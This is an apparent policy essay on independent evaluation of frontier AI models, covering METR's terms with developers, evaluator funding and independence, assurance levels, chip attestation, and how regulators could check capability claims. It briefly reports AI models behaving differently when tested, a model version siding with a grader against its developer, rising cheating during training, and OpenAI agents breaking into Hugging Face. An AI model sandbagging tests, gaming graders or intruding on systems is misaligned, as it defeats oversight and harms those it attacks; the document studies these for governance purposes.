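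The terms have not improved steadily. Four days after the acceleration assessment came out, METR (2026) published its summary on Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic had again been able to edit the text. The summary also appears in Anthropic's system card, so the company's say over the wording is unsurprising. METR had also made its observations by 23 September, before the newer terms, and it referred readers to the acceleration assessment for a fuller picture.

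### One evaluator inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report examined the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

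A company can influence a report without editing it. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected its decisions. It challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. An evaluator that didn't need to be invited back would probably have dropped those claims too, but might have challenged more redactions.

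METR also offered the companies a "silent exit", apparently meaning that a company could withdraw without METR telling the public. This may have made it easier for companies to sign up. But readers can't draw any conclusion from a company's absence, because they don't know whether it saw its results and withdrew or never took part.

METR's most damaging concession, for anyone who wants comparable data, was avoiding obvious comparisons between companies. It had tested four developers' internal models during the same period. Because one evaluator produced all the results, they could have been the best available comparable data on models that outsiders normally can't test. METR may have had to give up the comparisons to get all four companies to take part, since none would want to come last. It stands by its conclusions, and nothing it disclosed suggests they are wrong.

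### Bargaining over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 13 October 2026) reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks.

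Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms as they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

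Anthropic's reply doesn't fit all of its work with METR. The two had worked together for at least a year, yet Anthropic could veto the review that METR published a week after the reply. Jurkovic and colleagues say they had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced its new policy and expected different ones in future, so the reply is best read as describing Anthropic's newer contracts.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Evaluators who work inside a company are called embedded evaluators. They can watch a model develop during training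 and talk to the people building it, instead of only seeing it for two weeks before release.

Reuters also saw a contract. According to Stan's summary, it states that companies already using it allow evaluators to publish confidential details without the company's consent. METR had no such right in November, so evaluators are presumably working under very different terms. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator and the public rarely sees the terms.

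### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to want some control. An evaluator with an employee's access could learn how a company trains its models, which would be very valuable to a rival. Evaluators change jobs, and some work with several developers at once, so that information could reach one. Other details could help an attacker get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic gives both reasons for keeping evidence private and mentions information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

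Evaluators can also be hacked, and one that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, somebody systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both to be near misses.

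Evaluators can protect developers' confidential information by limiting who sees it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers in similar ways.

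The companies and evaluators have discussed other protections that would have greater drawbacks. One is to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, but staff might then be less willing to speak frankly, especially about their managers. Another is to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but an evaluator who knew only one developer's models would have less to compare them with.

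Confidentiality within the evaluator's team also doesn't settle what the public should see. Reuters points out that the information companies most want to keep secret can be the same information people need to judge a model's risk. In its 2025 review, METR judged Anthropic's redactions on four points:

- how much Anthropic had removed
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
- whether the company had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency
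- whether the missing information mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

METR concluded that the redactions were small and reasonable. They covered details that would plausibly have helped competitors, such as how Anthropic filters its training data. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic also described some of the missing evidence in general terms. For example, it disclosed that there was an estimate of how much more effective computing power it had used to train Claude Opus 4. This strongly supports the developers' position in that case, but it doesn't show that the much larger redactions a year later were reasonable.

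Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly that if evaluators publish only their judgements, other researchers can't learn which evidence is informative, so the field can't develop the standards that audits need. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about it that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Publication is therefore more important for AI evaluators than for financial auditors, who can keep a company's records secret partly because accountants already agree on what counts as revenue.

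### Who pays

METR relies on donations and the government institutes on taxpayers, but Anthropic is trying another arrangement with the consulting company Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluations. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards.

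Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A month later Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that losing one client wouldn't ruin it. But it helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has some interest in its customers trusting the models.

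A fee can discourage an evaluator from publishing criticism of its client. Suppose an evaluation contract brings an evaluator $10 million of profit a year and has four years left. A favourable report leaves a 10% chance that the client will cancel, and a critical one raises it to 40%. Publishing the critical report therefore costs the evaluator $12 million on average. If several developers paid into a fund and somebody else chose the evaluator, a developer could no longer punish criticism by cancelling the contract. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore such alternatives urgently. In the meantime, they would require evaluators to disclose financial ties and would use standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

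An unpaid evaluator can still lose its access, so not charging a fee removes only part of the problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that the two organizations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

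The criticism about authority is hard to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't tell its supervisors to leave. The social ties are a reason for caution, though METR's record is some evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support one of its main conclusions, and in November it published Anthropic's private doubts about its research pace.

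Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Many of them get money from the same charitable network, and people move between them and the AI companies. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) lists what he considers gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independence. The standard doesn't cover recent employment at the developer, past consulting or pending job offers, and it allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also can't stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators.

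These arguments are about incentives, and Bak-Coleman illustrates them with an invented case rather than a real distorted report. They still matter, because outsiders who can't see the evidence have little reason to trust a report besides the evaluator's independence. METR's acceleration assessment disclosed that a team member had turned down a job at Anthropic, which the standard would not have required, on Bak-Coleman's reading.

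### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit should state how much confidence it deserves, using a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company provides | Best current practice; proposed minimum for advanced AI |
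| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Fewer of the company's statements | Near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The full range, with enough evidence to rule out material deception | Nothing that could hide a material deception | Not yet feasible |

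METR's summary on Mythos 5.1 would fit the first level. The acceleration assessment had much of the access expected at the second level, including records and interviews. But it covered one question, relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores, and did not include the planned check of how the company divides its computing power.

Unlike audits at the lower levels, an AAL-4 audit would work on a dishonest company. For its 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment depended on, and asked follow-up questions, such as how accurate the company's monitoring was and whether any employee had reported concerns about the risk report. Anthropic answered in writing and in calls. Specific questions make it harder to mislead by omission, and a false written answer would be a serious risk for the company. But a developer prepared to lie could have given METR false answers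 or hand-picked documents, and METR had few ways to find out.

An audit also becomes less useful over time. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when the company changes something important. For example, a finding that Anthropic's classifiers worked would lapse if somebody turned them off for the contractors.

Some of the people behind the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI, which would get more work if governments or investors demanded audits. That is a reason to look closely at the cost of audits, but the scale is still useful because it makes it easier to see when an auditor is promising more than it can deliver.

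### Tests that a chip can certify

Secure hardware could remove some of the need for trust. Some chips have a protected area in which a program can run without the computer's owner being able to read or alter it. A developer and an evaluator could use it to run a test in this way:

1. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the evaluator loads its encrypted questions and scoring program. Neither can see what the other has loaded.
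2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of each file. This is a short code that would change if anyone altered even one of the model's weights.
3. The program runs the test inside the protected area.
4. The chip signs the score and the fingerprints with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. Anyone can use the manufacturer's public key to check the signature.

The signed result, called an attestation, shows that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. The developer doesn't have to trust the evaluator with its weights, and the evaluator doesn't have to trust the developer with its private questions. If LMArena and Meta had both published fingerprints, anyone could have seen in April 2025 that the high-scoring version of Maverick was not the one people could download. METR evaluated an early version of Mythos 5.2, and fingerprints would also show whether Anthropic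 had changed the model before release.

A genuine attestation can still support a misleading claim. A developer could run a test many times and publish only the best result, which the chip would still have signed correctly. The evaluator can prevent this by logging every run, but it can't log runs the developer does elsewhere with its own questions. An attestation also doesn't show whether the testers elicited the model's full ability, or whether the model recognised the test and behaved differently.

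An attestation also doesn't show what happens outside the test, such as whether a company keeps its classifiers running, unless the hardware that handles everyday use produces attestations too. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody with physical access to the machine has found a way to extract the chip's key. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary benchmark score, but less so if the result decides whether a company may release a product worth billions of dollars.

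### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An unpublished evaluation may still be useful if the developer fixes the problems it finds. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's sabotage report, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. At least 11 of the original 23 issues were therefore gone from the final list, and possibly more, because some of the final ones were new. Anthropic resolved some by changing the report and others by explaining something to METR. The exchange improved the public report, but someone who read only the final report would not know how weak parts of the draft had been.

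METR (2026) expected Anthropic to correct the February 2026 risk report and promised a further review if the changes materially affected METR's opinions. Companies can act quickly on a specific technical fault. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day.

A company would probably want to make these corrections anyway, since a security flaw harms its customers and a badly argued report embarrasses it. It is harder to tell whether an evaluation has changed an expensive decision. Five days after METR published its November review, Anthropic declared that its research-acceleration threshold had been met, but it gave its expectations for future models as the reason. METR agreed in each of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that the risk of catastrophe was low, so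 the reviews don't show what the company would do if an evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

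## What a regulator could do when a claim and the data disagree

Suppose developers make 100 claims and 10 of them are false. A comparison with reference data flags 60% of the false claims and, because the data are imperfect, 10% of the true ones. That makes six false claims and nine true ones, so only 40% of the flagged claims are false. If only two of the 100 claims were false, that share would drop to about 11%.

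A regulator that fined every flagged developer would therefore punish more honest companies than dishonest ones. Retesting the models first would be better. Suppose a retest catches 90% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, and its errors are independent of those in the first comparison. A claim that fails both checks is then false about 92% of the time. Failing both still wouldn't show that the developer lied, since a false claim can be an honest mistake.

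A regulator needs less proof to require safeguards than to impose a fine. Suppose extra safeguards on a flagged model would cost C and would prevent an expected harm of H if the developer's claim of low capability is false. If there is a 40% chance that the claim is false, the safeguards are worth having when 0.4H is greater than C, or when H is more than 2.5 times C. The regulator could reasonably require the safeguards while it retests the model and decide about a fine later.

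### What the law allows now

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws relevant to developers' risk claims. The three state laws place their main duties on large developers, defined as those that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

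| Law | Who checks claims | Against what | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney General | The developer's own documents and reports from its staff | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Attorney General and a new state office | The developer's documents, plus any further reports the office requires | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | An independent auditor and the Attorney General | Unredacted documents and internal controls | $1 million, then $3 million |
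| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The developer's documents and new tests of the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's September 2025 law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes their capability thresholds, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. This rule would probably cover a false report that a model had failed a bioweapons test, but not an inflated mathematics score.

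California doesn't require anyone to check these claims routinely. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Lawmakers dropped the audits, added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the rule on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers can't stay completely silent, because they have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they may become more guarded in interviews and blog posts.

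New York has the same rule and the same exception. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the penalties there too, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can consider additional reporting requirements. That power could matter more than the fines, because the office might use it to make developers disclose the test conditions behind a claim.

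Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer has to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may keep them at its offices and restrict note-taking. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

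The audit covers compliance with the Act's ban on false statements, so it could include checking whether a risk claim is true. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to rerun any tests, and a cautious auditor might check only that the developer followed its own procedures. The Act also requires large developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to compare developers' results, though none of the three state laws requires anyone to do so.

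The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a sequence that starts with requests for information and moves on to evaluations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's *Article 92* has allowed the office to test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. Detailed procedures followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

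Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers that intentionally or negligently break the rules or supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer can respond to the preliminary findings before the Commission decides. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

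The standards of fault in Europe and the three states may be fairly close, since a careless statement might not qualify as reasonable under the state laws. The fines differ much more. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million for a first violation in any of the states. If the developer has an even chance of being caught and keeps whatever it gained, a $1 million fine deters only false statements worth less than $500,000 to it. Avoiding safeguards or releasing a model a month earlier could easily be worth more.

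### Self-assessment elsewhere

Most other governments leave testing to the companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rules in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. Of these, 90 (66%) provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing both.

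Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Two of the six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the company that built the model to test it. Most of the provisions that name a kind of test don't set a passing score. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has no statutory powers and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

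The survey counts a line in a strategy paper the same as a clause in a statute, so the 66% figure doesn't measure the share of actual tests that companies run on themselves. The scarcity of binding rules is more informative, because it doesn't depend on how much weight each strategy paper deserves.

### Federal tests under unpublished rules

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies accepted a voluntary US government testing framework at a White House meeting on 4 August 2026, but the government did not plan to publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days of government review before release. A presidential order from June allows the government to classify its benchmarking process and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify.

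The public doesn't know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" get early access to the models. According to reports and a person familiar with the briefing, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out models with downloadable weights, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

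Nolan quotes critics of the arrangement who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only technology companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street called it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work and has co-sponsored a bill to make that happen.

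There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a detailed test of pathogen design could instruct an attacker, but there is less reason to hide the whole framework. If a developer announced that its model had passed the federal review, neither its customers nor an auditor in Illinois could tell what the model had passed. Tax authorities that use secret comparables create a similar problem, but they withhold them from every company, whereas a few large AI developers know rules that their smaller rivals don't.

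### Which tax tools AI regulators could borrow

Tax authorities have five tools that might help with a disputed capability threshold, and parts of four already exist for AI.

| Tool | Already in use or proposed for AI | Inference from tax |
|---|---|---|
| Records of test conditions | In use: developers keep unredacted copies of published documents. Proposed: outsiders review records of training. | A compulsory log of every run of a threshold test |
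| Shifted burden of proof | In use: EU developers may argue that a powerful model is an exception to the rules on systemic risk. | The developer has to answer a discrepancy or treat its model as over the threshold |
| Replacement value | None in the four laws | The regulator uses rival models' results in place of a rejected claim |
| Advance agreement on methods | In use: Google and an outside evaluator approved test code in advance. | A binding agreement on how to test for a threshold |
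| Later results | In use: developers report serious incidents. | Later findings create a presumption against the original claim |

### Records of test conditions

Tax authorities trust records more if the company made them at the time of a deal. The AI equivalent would be a log of every run of a threshold test, including the model version, prompts, tools, computing budget, number of tries and state of the safeguards.

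If a threshold is 50 points and a model would average 52 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 4, a single run will fall below 50 about 31% of the time, and there is an 84% chance that at least one of five runs will. A developer that can choose which of the five to report could therefore usually avoid the threshold without fabricating a result, but a complete log would show the other four runs.

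Current state laws require much less. If a developer redacts a document it has to publish, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. This doesn't cover runs that never appeared in any document.

Apollo, the outside evaluator, has proposed that outsiders also examine how a developer trained its model. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes three levels of access: intermediate versions of the model, the training data, and records of how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that worrying behaviour may appear partway through training and be hidden by the end, when most testing happens. Apollo found large changes during one training run of OpenAI's o3. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

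Keeping a log with software is cheap, but protecting it would cost more because a full record of biology tests could be dangerous if stolen. Developers would probably object that the records contain trade secrets, as they have in negotiations with evaluators. They could also get around the rule by leaving trial runs out of the log, or by accurately logging a test they put little effort into. Employees may know about missing runs, and California and Illinois protect certain safety staff who report violations, but New York's law has no such protection.

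### A shifted burden of proof

If reference data suggest that a model is over a threshold and its developer disagrees, a regulator could require the developer to treat the model as over the threshold until the developer shows otherwise. EU law has a similar rule for a related question. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer whose model meets the general condition for systemic risk may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. California also shifts the burden of proof in whistleblower retaliation cases, where the developer may have to prove that it would have taken the same action anyway.

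No low score can prove that a model lacks a capability, so it is hard to decide what evidence should be enough. A regulator might reasonably accept a low score if an outside team had a set budget, several weeks and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

Much of the cost would fall on honest companies. In the example at the start of this section, nine of the 15 flagged claims are honest. If each developer spent $2 million answering the regulator, the honest ones would pay $18 million of the $30 million total. Thierer's complaint about licensing would also apply more strongly here than to the voluntary federal reviews, because a developer that couldn't satisfy the regulator would have to accept restrictions on its product.

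A developer would gain nothing by delaying its answer if the safeguards had to stay on until the dispute was over. The regulator would also need reference data from outsiders, because low scores that developers report themselves might never trigger the rule.

### A value from the reference range

When a tax authority rejects a company's profit figure, it can substitute one from the arm's length range, often the median. An AI regulator might do the same if a developer reported a suspiciously low score and refused access for a retest.

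Suppose the threshold on a dangerous-capability test is 50, and the developer says its model scored 20. Outsiders have tested seven similar models, which scored 38, 44, 47, 49, 52, 58 and 63. The median is 49, so a regulator that used it in place of the developer's score would treat the model as below the threshold and require no extra safeguards, even though three of the seven similar models scored above 50.

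The median works better for a tax bill because the authority needs a single amount, and if some companies pay a little too much and others too little, the errors roughly cancel out. The authority can also refund money if it later finds a mistake. At a safety threshold, the figure decides whether a model gets safeguards at all. Unnecessary safeguards on one model don't make up for missing safeguards on another, and correcting the figure later wouldn't undo a catastrophe.

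The right choice depends on how much worse it is to omit needed safeguards than to require unneeded ones. A regulator that uses the median requires safeguards only if the model is more likely than not to be over the threshold. That is right if the harm prevented would be twice the cost of the safeguards. If the harm would be 20 times the cost, the regulator should act whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 5%, so it should choose a value near the top of the range. With only seven comparables, the safest choice is the highest, 63.

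Using the median would also reward developers for refusing a retest. A developer whose model would score 70 could refuse, accept the substitute score of 49 and avoid the safeguards. With a substitute score of 63, it would gain nothing by refusing.

A high substitute would mainly harm developers whose models really are weaker than their rivals'. A company that had removed virology papers from its training data, for example, could reasonably object to paying for safeguards that its model didn't need. It would also have less reason to remove such papers in future. To avoid this, the regulator should drop the substitute as soon as outsiders have tested the model properly.

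### Agreement on methods before the test

A company and a tax authority can agree in advance on how to set a price. An AI developer and a regulator could similarly agree on the tests, computing budget, number of tries and score that would count as crossing a threshold. If they did so before the model finished training, neither side would know which choices would favour it.

Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-governmental evaluator led by Miles Brundage, tried a small version of this in summer 2026. MINT reports that both sides approved the test code before Google's model and AVERI's questions went into a protected area on Google's hardware. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused safety questions and gave Google a confidential report, but the public never saw a score.

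The protected hardware needed less than 5% more computing. The larger burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. AVERI also had to accept some code that it couldn't inspect, and Google's own services helped verify that the hardware was running the approved code. The trial shows that two parties can agree on a method while keeping their secrets, but it didn't remove the need to trust Google.

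Under EU law, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about internal testing and safeguards before requesting access to its model. The dialogue is meant to gather information, so the two sides would need a further legal basis to make an agreement binding.

An agreement would also have to expire quickly. Tax agreements often last for years, but a test of AI can become too easy in a few months. Both sides should be able to reopen the agreement if someone finds a better way to elicit the capability. They should also write down what happens when the agreement ends, since Coca-Cola and the IRS are still in court over a formula whose formal term ended in 1995.

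A developer that knew the test methods could train its model to do badly on the tests, or stop improving exactly the skills they measure. Keeping the questions secret would make this harder. Smaller developers might object that large companies would negotiate the standards in private, a complaint some have made about the federal framework. The regulator could answer much of this objection by publishing the agreed methods without the questions.

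### Later results as evidence

Suppose a developer reports that its model is below a threshold, and six months later outside researchers get the same model to do what the developer said it couldn't. A regulator could follow the tax rule on hard-to-value assets and presume that the original claim was wrong. The developer could rebut this by producing records of a thorough test, or by showing that the researchers used a method nobody knew about when the model was released. Courts would have to consider similar evidence under the state laws, because the good-faith exception depends on whether a statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

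Developers already have to report some later evidence. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. But most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or other serious harm. If a researcher found that a model could design a pathogen and nobody used the design, the developer would usually not have to report the finding under these rules. A regulator would need another way to collect such findings.

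Searching old records can uncover problems that a developer missed at the time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI used better monitoring to search old records of its models' reasoning. According to MINT, the search showed that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model that carried out the attack. Outsiders also investigated the break-in, but they did not examine how the behaviour arose in training because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

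The regulator would need the original version of a model to repeat an old test, so developers would have to store old versions and protect them from theft. Otherwise, developers could make later checks harder by withdrawing a model soon after release. Companies would also object to years of uncertainty, as Meta has in its tax dispute. A time limit on later checks would help, as would a margin of error so that developers weren't penalized for small differences.

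Evidence that emerges after a model's release can help a regulator judge the developer's next claim, although it can't undo the release, especially if people have already downloaded the model's weights. Suppose a developer's record raises the chance that its next claim is false from 10% to 30%. If the same comparison with reference data flags that claim, the chance that it is false is 72%, rather than the 40% it would be without that record, and the regulator has good reason to retest that developer's model first.
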